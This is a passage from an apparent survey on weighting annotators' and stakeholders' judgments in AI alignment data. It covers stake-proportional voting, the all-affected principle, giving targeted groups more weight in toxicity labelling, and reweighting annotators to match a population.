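A defender of moral expertise can reply that some people see more in a moral question than others. A woman who has considered an abortion may know which kinds of advice felt like pressure, and someone who has thought hard about a dilemma may notice considerations that others overlook. This is a good reason to make sure such people are heard, and the moral graph is one way to do so. But to decide how much extra weight to give them, a developer would have to know how much more often they are right, and there are no questions with agreed answers on which to test them. Estimating competence from how often people agree with other participants would favor those who hold the majority view. In a society that accepted slavery, it would have given early opponents of slavery lower ratings.

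Abramowitz and Mattei note that when nothing is known about the voters' competence or the correct answer, a majority vote is the only reasonable way to combine their judgments. So even if a contested moral question has a correct answer that nobody has an agreed way to check, a developer who cares only about accuracy and can't tell who is more competent has no basis for unequal weights.

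## Should people count in proportion to what they have at stake?

A developer who cannot tell whose moral judgment is better may still know whose life a decision will change more. A person's stake is how much better or worse off they would be under one option than under another. Weighting people by their stakes does not require a question to have a correct answer, so it avoids the main obstacle to giving experts more weight on moral questions. But the developer has to compare how much different people stand to gain or lose.

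### From having a say to having a proportionate say

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Many theorists take its modern form from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought in 1970 that it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion.

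The principle determines who takes part but not how much each person counts. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They measure stakes by the decision's effect on how well a person's life goes, not by money or strength of feeling.

If votes are weighted by stake, people get equal votes when their stakes are about equal, as citizens' stakes arguably are in a national election. Someone with no stake gets no vote, which is why a town decides its own local affairs. When only one person has a stake, as in what she believes or where she lives, she decides alone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore see individual rights as an application of the same principle, whereas most theorists see them as a limit on majority rule.

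They argue that proportional power shows people more respect than equal power does. When stakes differ greatly, equal votes put those with a lot to lose under the control of people who hardly care. Proportional power also gives people more control over the decisions that shape their lives.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not extend the principle to expertise. They argue that knowing whether a policy will work does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests, so experts should influence the result by persuading voters. They allow an exception where all voters have the same interests and differ only in what they know, which is what the expert weights in the jury theorems assume.

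### Why stake weights maximise welfare

Suppose ten people must share one chatbot setting, either permissive or restrictive. Seven of them would each gain 1 unit of well-being from the permissive setting, and the other three would each lose 5. With equal votes, the group adopts the permissive setting by 7 to 3, and total well-being falls by 8. If each vote has a weight equal to the voter's stake, the group rejects it by 15 to 7.

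This works for any decision between two options. Let uᵢ be person i's well-being under the permissive setting minus their well-being under the restrictive one. Their stake is the size of this difference, |uᵢ|. If they vote sincerely for what is better for them, their vote is +1 when uᵢ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The weighted total is

Σᵢ |uᵢ| × (vote of i) = Σᵢ uᵢ,

which is the change in everyone's well-being added together. The option with more weighted votes is therefore always the one with more total well-being, provided that people vote sincerely and someone has measured the stakes correctly.

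Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that knowing people's stakes doesn't remove the need for a vote, because a person's stake is how much a decision matters to them, not which option they favor. A developer might know that a rule about medical advice matters a great deal to people with chronic illnesses without knowing whether they would welcome it.

Their own theorem is more general because it can give priority to people who are badly off. It replaces each person's well-being with a function f that rises more slowly as well-being increases, and sets each person's weight to the change in their f. If f is the natural logarithm, someone whose well-being would rise from 1 to 2 gets a weight of 0.69, while someone whose well-being would rise from 100 to 150 gets 0.41. The weighted vote then picks the option with the highest total of f.

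With more than two options, the developer has to calculate new weights for each pair. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* suggests weighting each person by the largest difference between any two possible outcomes for them, which is simpler but can give the wrong answer. Suppose one person values options x, y and z at 10, 11 and 0, and another values them at 3, 0 and 0. Option x has the highest total. In a vote between x and y, the first person has a stake of 1 in y and the second has a stake of 3 in x, so x should win. Under Tännsjö's measure their weights are 11 and 3, so y wins because the first person strongly dislikes z, which isn't in the vote.

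The proof also concerns a voter's weight, not their voting power, which is how often they can change the result. Annotators B and C in the earlier 80–10–10 example had some weight but no power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept such gaps because the weights, rather than the power, must match the stakes for the best option to win, and because weight and power differ little in large electorates.

The seven people in the example have no selfish reason to accept a rule under which they lose. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen, in *Studies on the Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Bowman, 2022), asks instead which rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what decisions lay ahead or how much they would have at stake. Douglas Rae had earlier argued for simple majority rule because it puts a person on the winning side as often as possible. Berndt Rasmussen points out that someone who cares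 more about winning when the stakes are high should choose stake weights. If a person faced the chatbot decision ten times, once in each of the ten positions, equal votes would leave them 8 units worse off, even though they would win seven times.

### Setting weights decision by decision

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend proportional weights on grounds of personal autonomy rather than as a way to maximise welfare. On their view, a person's weight in a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects them compared with everyone else, not on how many votes they have elsewhere.

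They illustrate this with three people and three proposals, each of which matters enormously to one person and very little to the others. The table adds numbers for the stakes.

| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | for (stake 5) | against (1) | against (1) |
| B | against (1) | for (5) | against (1) |
| C | against (1) | against (1) | for (5) |
| Equal votes | rejected 2–1 | rejected 2–1 | rejected 2–1 |
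| Stake weights | adopted 5–2 | adopted 5–2 | adopted 5–2 |

With equal votes, everyone loses the decision they care about most and wins two that hardly matter to them.

In 2014, Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a rival scheme in which everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. A person with many interests therefore has to spread their votes more thinly. Goodin and Tanasoca wanted everyone to have equal power over the world as a whole, so a vote in a powerful country uses up more of a person's share. Angell and Huseby object with an example. Albert votes in France and Brita votes in Sweden, and both fall in love with someone in Australia, which gives them the same interest in its border rules. Albert would get less say than Brita over those rules only because France is more powerful than Sweden. Angell and Huseby call this resource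 fetishism because the scheme equalises voting power for its own sake and ignores what people need it for.

They also reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme because it gives priority to the badly off. Disadvantaged voters may support policies that make injustice worse, and giving them extra votes would then defeat the scheme's purpose. People also disagree about what justice requires, and a formula that builds in one theory of justice keeps them from deciding that question themselves. Finally, someone barely affected by a decision could outweigh someone whose life plans depend on it, as in the logarithmic example above, where a gain of 1 got more weight than a gain of 50.

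They also make a weaker objection, that under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme two equally well-off people would have equal stakes even if the decision affected one greatly and the other barely. This does not fit the theorem, in which each person's weight depends on how much the decision changes their position.

The two views are also closer than this dispute suggests, because both give some priority to the worse off. A critic of proportional weights can say that rich people own more and therefore have more at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that large sums of money need not mean strong interests, and that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. A few poor people who might lose a site important to their way of life can therefore outweigh a billionaire's investment. However, Angell and Huseby judge who is worse off by autonomy, and leave broader questions of distributive justice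 to the voters.

### Letting voters do the weighing

Tanasoca later looked for a way to respect stakes while giving each person one equal vote. In *Proportionality in its place* (Tanasoca, 2025), citizens have two roles. As claim-makers, they explain what they want from a decision, including how it would affect them. As adjudicators, they weigh everyone's claims in proportion to how much each claimant has at stake, and then vote.

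In the chatbot example, each of the seven would compare their group's total gain of 7 with the others' total loss of 15 and vote against the setting they personally prefer. Even if only three of the seven voted this way, the permissive setting would lose by 6 to 4.

This method satisfies anonymity and needs no official register of stakes, but each voter now has to measure the stakes. The three with the most to lose depend on the others to listen, to believe them and to care, and an indifferent majority can still ignore them. Stake weights would protect them even from selfish voters. The two approaches can also work together. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that if some voters consider the good of others as well as their own, the weighted majority for the better option generally grows.

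### Measuring stakes when people can exaggerate

There is no agreed unit for comparing one person's loss with another's gain. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would take the measure from a theory of justice, but that is open to Angell and Huseby's objection that people disagree about justice. In practice, rough comparisons are often enough. In the chatbot example, the weighted vote gives the right result as long as the developer estimates the three people's losses at more than 2⅓ each. The true figure is 5, so the developer can underestimate it by slightly more than half. When stakes are close to equal, the developer can't rely on rough estimates, but equal votes will usually do little damage.

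How consistently an annotator chooses between responses is not a reliable measure of how much they have at stake. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) model each person's choices with the same logistic function that developers use to train reward models. On this model, someone who picks the same response 95% of the time values it 2.94 units more than the alternative, and someone who picks it 60% of the time values it 0.41 units more. The first figure is about seven times the second, but the first person may be more decisive, or have paid closer attention, rather than have more at stake. A developer who treated these numbers as stakes would therefore give more weight to people who choose more consistently.

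Asking people directly creates a different problem, because they can exaggerate their stakes. If one of the seven claims a stake of 10 when the truth is 1, the permissive setting wins by 16 to 15. The three opponents then have a reason to exaggerate too, and soon the reported numbers no longer show what people have at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. One solution is to hold a separate vote on each kind of request the system will face and count only which response each person prefers. Exaggeration then has no effect, but in the simplest version, where everyone's vote counts equally, the permissive setting again wins by 7 to 3.

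To weight votes by stakes and still prevent exaggeration, a developer can fix the weights before the vote, using information that voters do not control. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that once the weights are fixed, a voter choosing between two options can do no better than to vote sincerely, just as under simple majority rule. But whoever sets the weights needs detailed facts about people's lives, and Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting these facts could intrude on privacy.

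Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe rules that maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. A limit of 4 units per person would block the permissive setting no matter how many people wanted it. The developer still has to know how large the biggest losses are, but not everyone else's stakes.

Some voting methods let people show their stakes through their choices. Berndt Rasmussen mentions storable votes, which people can save for the decisions that matter most to them; qualitative voting, in which they can put more of their votes on some issues than on others; and logrolling, in which they trade votes. These methods discourage exaggeration because people can't use the same vote on two issues. They show how much a decision matters to someone compared with other decisions, but not compared with how much it matters to other people. Someone with little at stake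 in any decision gets as many votes as someone with a great deal at stake in all of them. In this respect the methods resemble Goodin and Tanasoca's equal shares of voting power, which may be more useful as a practical substitute for measuring stakes than as an ideal.

Charging money for votes makes it possible to compare different people's stakes, but only if money is worth the same to all of them. In quadratic voting, v votes cost v² units of money, so each extra vote costs about 2v. A person keeps buying votes until the next one costs as much as it is worth to them, and its worth is their stake times the chance that one vote changes the result. Everyone therefore buys votes in proportion to their stakes, as long as they value money equally and see the same chance of changing the result. If the seven supporters are richer and a dollar matters only a third as much to them, they buy three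 times as many votes, and the permissive setting wins by 21 to 15. Giving everyone the same number of tokens instead would remove the advantage of wealth, but a fixed budget of tokens has the same limitation as storable votes.

### Who counts as affected, and who decides

Someone has to decide whose stakes to measure before anyone can measure them. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, describes the regress this creates. If a group votes on who belongs to it, someone must first decide who may vote on that, and so on without end.

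A further difficulty, identified by Goodin, is that who is affected can depend on the decision itself. Suppose a developer can spend its budget either on better medical answers or on support for another language. If it chooses the medical answers, nothing changes for speakers of that language, but they still had something at stake because the other choice would have helped them. Goodin concludes that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. In *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011), he accepts that this means a worldwide vote on everything, at least as an ideal.

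Votes cast at random can change an outcome, which undermines the argument that including too many people does no harm because those with nothing at stake will vote at random. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but in which a million others may also vote. If those million toss coins, the gap between their two totals will typically be around 1,000 votes. Even if the 1,000 affected people all agree, they lose about 16% of the time, and if they split 600 to 400, their majority prevails only 58% of the time. Lagerspetz's more serious objection is that uninterested people often vote from prejudice or trivial interests. If 501,000 of the million vote one way, they outvote the affected group even when it is unanimous. Stake weights remove both problems by giving those million people a weight of zero, but only if someone has identified them correctly.

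Other theorists limit who is included. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would count only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, would count only effects on a person's ability to develop their capacities and govern their own life, and would make people's claims proportional to those effects. Warren's limit also answers a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several people want to marry a woman who loves somebody else. Her choice affects them all, but they get no vote on it, because a vote would take away her control over her own life.

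On the regress, Tännsjö argues that the principle can serve as an ideal for judging a political system however the system came about. He also thinks a small founding group could settle who belongs, and suggests having 15 randomly chosen people elect that group. Bachmann and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They think stakeholders' weights may need to change between stages of development, and that the public should set these weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone still has to choose the council, but a random draw at least gives nobody an advantage and requires no prior agreement about stakes.

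Dahl worried about the scope of the principle. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in United States elections because the results affected their country so profoundly. Dahl also saw that the same residents might need to vote on schools but not on zoning, and that people who pay more tax might claim more votes. Fung and Gray reply that some of these supposedly absurd implications may be advantages in a world of cross-border pollution and trade. They add that people can have influence without a vote, for example through a right to speak or a requirement that decision-makers review how their choices affect others.

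The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those who must obey the resulting laws. It is narrower and usually makes the electorate easier to identify in advance. But it does not match existing electorates, since tourists must follow a country's road rules but cannot vote there. Warren objects that it leaves out people whom another country's decisions harm without binding them. The principle also assumes an authority that makes binding rules. A company that sells a chatbot does not legislate, so the principle offers little guidance on who should have a say in how the chatbot behaves.

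### Users, non-users and the wider public

Writers on AI have mostly adopted the broader principle. Conitzer and colleagues start from a stakeholder population of everyone an AI system will affect, and say that a developer would ideally consider all their preferences. Bachmann and colleagues also count everyone affected, which will often include the general public. They add that counting them could begin with the decision whether to build the system at all.

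The people with something at stake include more than the system's users. Designers call people whom a system can affect even though they never interact with it "indirect stakeholders." If a chatbot gives an employer false information about a job applicant, the applicant may lose far more than the employer does, yet may never have used the chatbot. Feedback collected only from users gives such people a weight of zero. Using paid annotators does not solve this, since *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that their preferences may shape how a model treats people quite unlike them. The same work describes efforts to gather feedback from the communities that AI affects most.

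A widely used system may also affect everyone slightly through its influence on society. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether everybody is a stakeholder once a system faces the public. Answering yes is less troubling under proportional weights, because someone with a tiny stake gets only a tiny weight. But small stakes add up. If ten million people would each lose 0.001 from a setting, their total weight is 10,000, twice that of 1,000 people who would each gain 5. Developers who weight people by their stakes must therefore let a widespread minor loss outweigh a concentrated serious benefit in such cases, unless they give priority to larger stakes or protect some interests separately.

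How much a person has at stake also depends on how often a request comes up. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate each person's welfare as an average over the requests the deployed system will face. A response that lowers someone's welfare by 5 units but comes up once in a thousand requests counts as an average loss of 0.005 per request. This is the right figure for total welfare, but it can hide how severe a rare harm is, which is a reason to use limits on harm alongside the average.

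None of these weights helps people who are not in the sample. If 1,000 people in a population of about ten million have a large stake, a random panel of 1,000 has about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. A developer who wants to count them in proportion to their stakes would have to look for them specifically. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators could also represent the public where decisions need technical knowledge. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each organisation, and whether it represents the people it claims to.

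## What changes when the targets of harmful content count for more?

Harmful content often has an identifiable target, which makes it a natural case for giving some people more weight. Detection models are usually trained on majority labels. These labels work well when annotators' mistakes are random, but badly when a small group notices something the others miss.

Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a group that a comment demeans. All of them consider it toxic, but only 20% of the other annotators do. A randomly chosen annotator then calls the comment toxic 28% of the time, and a majority of five does so only 14% of the time. As with the misleading questions discussed earlier, adding more annotators would not help. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a majority label can mismeasure harm for the people most exposed to it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021)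 gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of mostly young crowdworkers.

A majority can also see harm where the targeted group does not. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asians as less toxic. Giving targets more weight would therefore mean removing less content about some groups and more about others.

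### Knowing about harm and bearing it

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons for consulting the group that a statement may harm. The group's members probably have the most relevant experience, and the statement affects them most. The first reason supports expert weights and the second supports stake weights, so they need different evidence.

The argument from knowledge holds only if members judge more accurately than outsiders, which researchers can rarely check. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) came close to checking this by testing how well annotators recognised the emotions that writers had expressed in their posts. Annotators from the writer's own group did better than outsiders. This suggests that membership brings some knowledge, although recognising a writer's feelings differs from judging whether a comment harms its target.

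People may also object more to attacks on their own side without knowing any more about those attacks. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged 55.3% of abusive comments aimed at their own side and 49.4% of equivalent comments aimed at the other. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found a similar tendency among hate speech annotators, but it was mild and not universal.

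If the targets of harmful content are biased, that weakens the argument for giving them extra weight because of what they know, but not the argument for doing so because of what they have at stake. Someone can be biased about an insult and still be the person it hurts. A developer could consult well-informed outsiders instead if knowledge is the reason for the extra weight, but not if stakes are the reason.

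### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a developer decide how many seats each group gets on a simulated jury. They used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, with five ratings of each on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators had also given their race, gender, political affiliation and other characteristics. The system works in four steps:

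1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. Much like a film recommendation system, it combines the content with the annotator's past ratings and group memberships.
2. The developer specifies the jury, for example six women and six men, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian jurors.
3. The system randomly draws annotators who fit this description and predicts each one's rating.
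4. It averages the predicted ratings, repeats the draw many times (100 in the evaluation) and reports the median jury's result, so that one unusual set of jurors has little effect.

A developer can vary the jury's composition by comment, for example by reserving half the seats for women when a post mentions #MeToo. The system can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse a verdict.

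Averaging the ratings lets a minority of jurors change the result. Suppose jurors from the targeted group rate a comment 3 and everyone else rates it 0. If the group holds four of the 12 seats, the average reaches 1, the threshold for calling the comment toxic. Under a majority vote, which the system uses when jurors choose between categories, the group would need seven seats.

The model predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

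To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities and analysed the juries of 16. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as large as in the training data, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large. The training data were 74% White, so about nine jurors in 12 were non-White. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The form may also have influenced their choices. Only one of its seven racial categories was White, so a moderator who spread the seats evenly across the categories would have produced a jury that was 86% non-White.

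On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The reversed decisions tended to be about more divisive comments, on which pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. But the juries differed from the classifier in both underlying model and composition, so the model alone may account for some of the reversals. A simulated jury with the same composition as the training data would have been a better comparison. The reversal rate also doesn't show whether the new decisions were better.

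### Predicting the targeted group's view

Jury learning relies on the developer to recognise whom a comment targets, and a developer from outside the group may not. Fleisig and colleagues automated this step using the same ratings. One model identifies the groups a comment may harm. Another predicts each annotator's rating from the comment, the annotator's demographic details and their answers to a short survey about online content. The system then uses the predicted ratings of annotators who belong to those groups.

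Fleisig and colleagues' model predicted the targeted group's average rating with an error of 0.59 points, 22% lower than the 0.76 of a model given no information about the annotators. It was less reliable at identifying which groups a comment targeted. In 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it got the groups exactly right in 58% and at least partly right in 81%. In the other 19%, the extra weight would have gone to the wrong people or to nobody. The researchers suggest using the predictions to flag comments on which the group may disagree with the majority, so that moderators can look again. They do not see the predictions as a substitute for recruiting members of the group.

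### How differently do targeted people rate?

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, collected ratings directly from members of targeted groups. Three pools of American raters judged the same 25,500 news comments. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and the third, the control pool, as neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which produced 382,500 annotations.

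The overall differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American pool. The control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to label a comment an insult.

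Raters disagreed more about some individual comments than these averages suggest, and in both directions. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. One sarcastic comment was about a man not being "brown enough" to count as a terrorist. All the control raters called it toxic, but none of the African American raters did. The reverse happened with a comment complaining that a news story had not mentioned that a killer was black and the victims white. A model trained only on the control pool's ratings would learn to penalise the joke about racism and accept the racial insinuation.

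Some of the 12% is probably chance, since five raters will sometimes disagree with another five from the same population. A second control pool would have shown how often this happens. Comments with large disagreements did mention African American or LGBTQ identities more often than comments with none (71% compared with about 50%). That suggests identity mattered, although such comments may also be harder for anyone to judge.

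*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found similarly modest differences for AI-generated images. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters. A Black rater gave the higher harm score with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

The gap was clearer for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate social media comments on a ten-point scale. Disabled raters gave the 175 ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.07, and non-disabled raters gave them 6.01, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Four language models from 2024 averaged between 5.32 and 6.91.

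The models often missed ableism in friendly language. Disabled raters gave a toxicity score of 9.67 to a comment that autism is a gift because it makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. But some models also gave high ableism scores to comments that disabled people did not find ableist. Claude gave 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled raters gave it 1.33. Changing the removal threshold would not fix both errors, because a lower threshold would catch more of the first kind of comment but wrongly remove more of the second.

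A later study found that disabled people agreed with a model's annotations as often as with those of other disabled people. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, used GPT-4o to write short stories about disabled characters. They recruited 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases, explain the problem and suggest corrections, then edited GPT-4o's summaries of the answers into one annotation per story. Another 106 disabled people compared these with GPT-4o's own annotations, believing that both came from an AI. Average agreement was 72.3% for each, but 43.9% of participants preferred the AI's version and 23.4% the human one. Participants liked the AI's clarity and consistency, and some found the human version wordy or illogical, which may be partly because it combined many people's answers.

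A model that matched disabled people's labels could replace them if their knowledge were the only reason to consult them, but not if they are consulted because they bear the harm. Models used as raters can also treat targets unequally. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that language models identified hatefulness more readily than expected in comments about Muslims, and generally less readily in comments about gay people.

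### Which judgments should count equally?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that equal weighting suits some kinds of judgment but not others. They distinguish welfare preferences, which concern what is good for the person answering, from all-things-considered preferences, which also consider morality and other people's interests.

Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting their answers equally makes sense for finding out what users would enjoy, but much less sense for deciding whether the model should have this ability, because the question left out the claims of copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, on the principle that mutual respect requires taking their claims seriously.

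Toxicity ratings are a third kind of judgment, about whether a text meets a standard. An annotator who calls a comment harmless is not reporting a benefit to themselves, so adding up such answers does not measure anyone's welfare. If most annotators fail to recognise antisemitic tropes, equal weights build that failure into the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose choosing annotators who are most directly affected by the harm, either to give them priority or because they tend to know more about it. They add that when people disagree strongly, a developer might even give all the weight to the person who objects most.

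A count of users' preferences cannot settle a moral question, but this does not show that the targets should settle it either. An overall judgment about removing a comment must also consider the interests of its author and readers, and the targets may have no special knowledge of those. Giving all the weight to the strongest objector also means that one mistake can decide the result. If each of 50 annotators has a 2% chance of choosing the most severe rating by accident, at least one will do so on about 64% of comments.

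Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, similarly argues for starting with the people an AI system is most likely to harm, because panels drawn from the general public risk diluting their concerns with the opinions of people with less at stake. Young accepts that this approach will not represent everyone, but expects it to produce specific, actionable changes. This is a good reason to let affected people identify problems, but a weaker reason to let them decide every trade-off alone.

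### Disagreement within the group

A developer who wants to give a group more weight has to work out what the group thinks, and its members often disagree. Smith and colleagues measured agreement among disabled annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.175 for people with reduced mobility to 0.396 for people with intellectual or learning disabilities. One participant thought people who had not "lived in an autistic mind" should not have much of an opinion. Another thought the project underestimated how resilient disabled people are.

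The rule for combining opinions within a group can matter as much as the group's overall weight. Smith and colleagues included a phrase in the merged annotation if at least two of the 15 to 18 people who read the story flagged it for a similar reason. A majority rule would have been much stricter and could have hidden the views of a minority within the disabled community, just as an ordinary majority label hides the views of disabled people.

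*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs (insults that some members of a group now use for themselves), likewise objects that comparing insiders with outsiders can assume that all members of a group experience hate alike. Results from jury learning also suggest that group labels leave out most of what distinguishes annotators. A version given only annotators' groups reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, while the full version, which also learned from each annotator's own ratings, reduced it to 0.61.

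### Guessing views and protecting identities

Most annotators in this dataset rated only about 20 comments, so the models must infer much of each person's views from those of similar people. These inferences can be poor for frequent targets of abuse. Fleisig and colleagues report an average error above 1.24 points for transgender annotators, compared with 0.73 for members of targeted groups overall.

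More personal information can improve the predictions, but it also makes annotators easier to identify. Over 91% of the distinct combinations of survey and demographic answers in the dataset belonged to just one person, so removing names and ID numbers does not make people anonymous. Developers may not need so much detail. Fleisig and colleagues found that a model given only an annotator's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem did as well as one given their full demographic profile. Even this may be too much to ask in a country that persecutes the targeted group, because its members might not be able to identify themselves safely.

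### The burden on those asked

Giving a group more influence by collecting more of its ratings means exposing its members to more abuse. If a group makes up 5% of annotators and a developer wants it to supply half of the 5,000 ratings on comments about its members, those members would have to provide 2,500 ratings instead of 250. The developer could instead give each of the 250 ratings a weight of 19, but this would magnify any mistakes in them.

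Goyal and colleagues limited exposure by drawing no more than 30% of their comments from those an existing classifier rated as likely to be toxic. Phutane and colleagues worded questions in the third person, let participants skip them and provided mental health resources. In *Harm is not Universal* (2026), disability experts annotated AI-generated images, while members of the disabled community only checked the guidelines. This arrangement protected community members from distressing and possibly exploitative work. It is easier to defend if the purpose is to draw on knowledge of the harm than if it is to give the people harmed a say.

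Jury learning also reduces the work, because a person's 20 ratings can inform decisions about thousands of other comments. But the people whose views it simulates never see those comments and cannot correct a wrong prediction.

### When two affected groups disagree

Some comments affect two groups in different ways, as when someone accuses members of one minority of attacking another. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with such cases. When a comment has several targets, the method pools annotators from all the targeted groups, so the group with more annotators has more influence on the average.

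Goyal and colleagues found that training a model on one group's labels can make it worse for another group. They tested how well models distinguished harmless comments that mentioned a group from toxic comments that did not. The model trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control model on the term "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better on all three, so such trade-offs are not inevitable. They do not settle what a developer should do when groups of raters disagree.

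Jury learning makes the developer's choice visible, though it does not resolve the conflict either. If one affected group would rate a comment 3 and the other 0, the jury finds the comment toxic when the first group has four of the 12 seats, but not when it has three. Gordon and colleagues recommend that developers publish the jury's composition and let the people concerned test alternatives and challenge the choice.

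## How are annotators reweighted to match a population, and what does it change?

A developer who builds a simulated jury has to decide how many seats each group gets. Using each group's share of the population in a census makes that decision less arbitrary. Annotators rarely match those shares, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from them to a broader population of users. Survey researchers have long had the same problem with their respondents, and AI developers can borrow their solutions.

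### Post-stratification

The simplest solution is post-stratification. The developer sorts annotators into groups and gives each person in group s the weight

w_s = P_s / S_s,

where P_s is the group's share of the population and S_s is its share of the sample. People in under-represented groups get weights above 1, and people in over-represented groups get weights below 1.

Suppose 1,000 annotators say whether they approve of a chatbot's answer, and 800 of them are under 40, but only half the population is. If 60% of the younger annotators and 30% of the older ones approve, raw approval is (480 + 60)/1,000, or 54%. Post-stratification gives each younger annotator a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Weighted approval is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%, so a majority no longer approves.

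With two groups, reweighting changes the result by the error in one group's share of the sample times the gap between the groups' approval rates, which here is 0.3 × 30 points = 9 points. If younger and older annotators approved at the same rate, reweighting would not change the result.

They would still make the result less precise, because it would depend heavily on 200 people. Kish's formula, which earlier reduced a hundred weighted comparisons to 42, gives the effective sample size:

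n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

The 1,000 annotators are therefore about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. The margin of error rises from 3.1 points to about 3.9, so the developer can still be fairly confident that most of the population disapproves. With 100 annotators in the same proportions, the margin would be about 12 points, too wide for the developer to tell whether most of the population disapproves.

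### Several traits at once

Matching a population on many traits is harder. Five traits with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, more than the number of annotators in the example. The developer may also lack population figures for these combinations. They may know that half the population is under 40 and that 40% have a degree, but not how many people under 40 have one.

Raking needs only the population's total for each trait, and adjusts the weights for one trait at a time. Suppose 500 of the younger annotators and 100 of the older ones have degrees. Weighting by age leaves graduates at 56% of the weighted sample. Weighting by education then brings them down to 40%, but also lowers the share under 40 to 48%. After a second round of both adjustments, graduates are at 40% and people under 40 at 49.97%, so the developer can stop. Raking matches the total for each trait but cannot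 correct how the traits are combined. If age and education are more strongly associated among annotators than in the population, they still will be after raking.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification is designed for groups that are too small to trust on their own. The developer fits a model that predicts people's answers from their traits. The model pulls each group's estimate towards what the rest of the data suggest, and pulls harder when the group is small. In a simplified version, a group of n people gets the estimate

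(n × group's approval + k × overall approval) / (n + k),

where k is smaller the more the groups differ from each other. If k is 16 and overall approval is 50%, a group of four people who all approve gets an estimate of 60%, while a group of 400 who all approve gets 98%. The developer then multiplies each group's estimate by its population share and adds the results. The drawback is that a small group with truly unusual views will look more ordinary than it is.

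### Which model wins depends on who is asked

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested how much the choice of sample matters. They used Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100.

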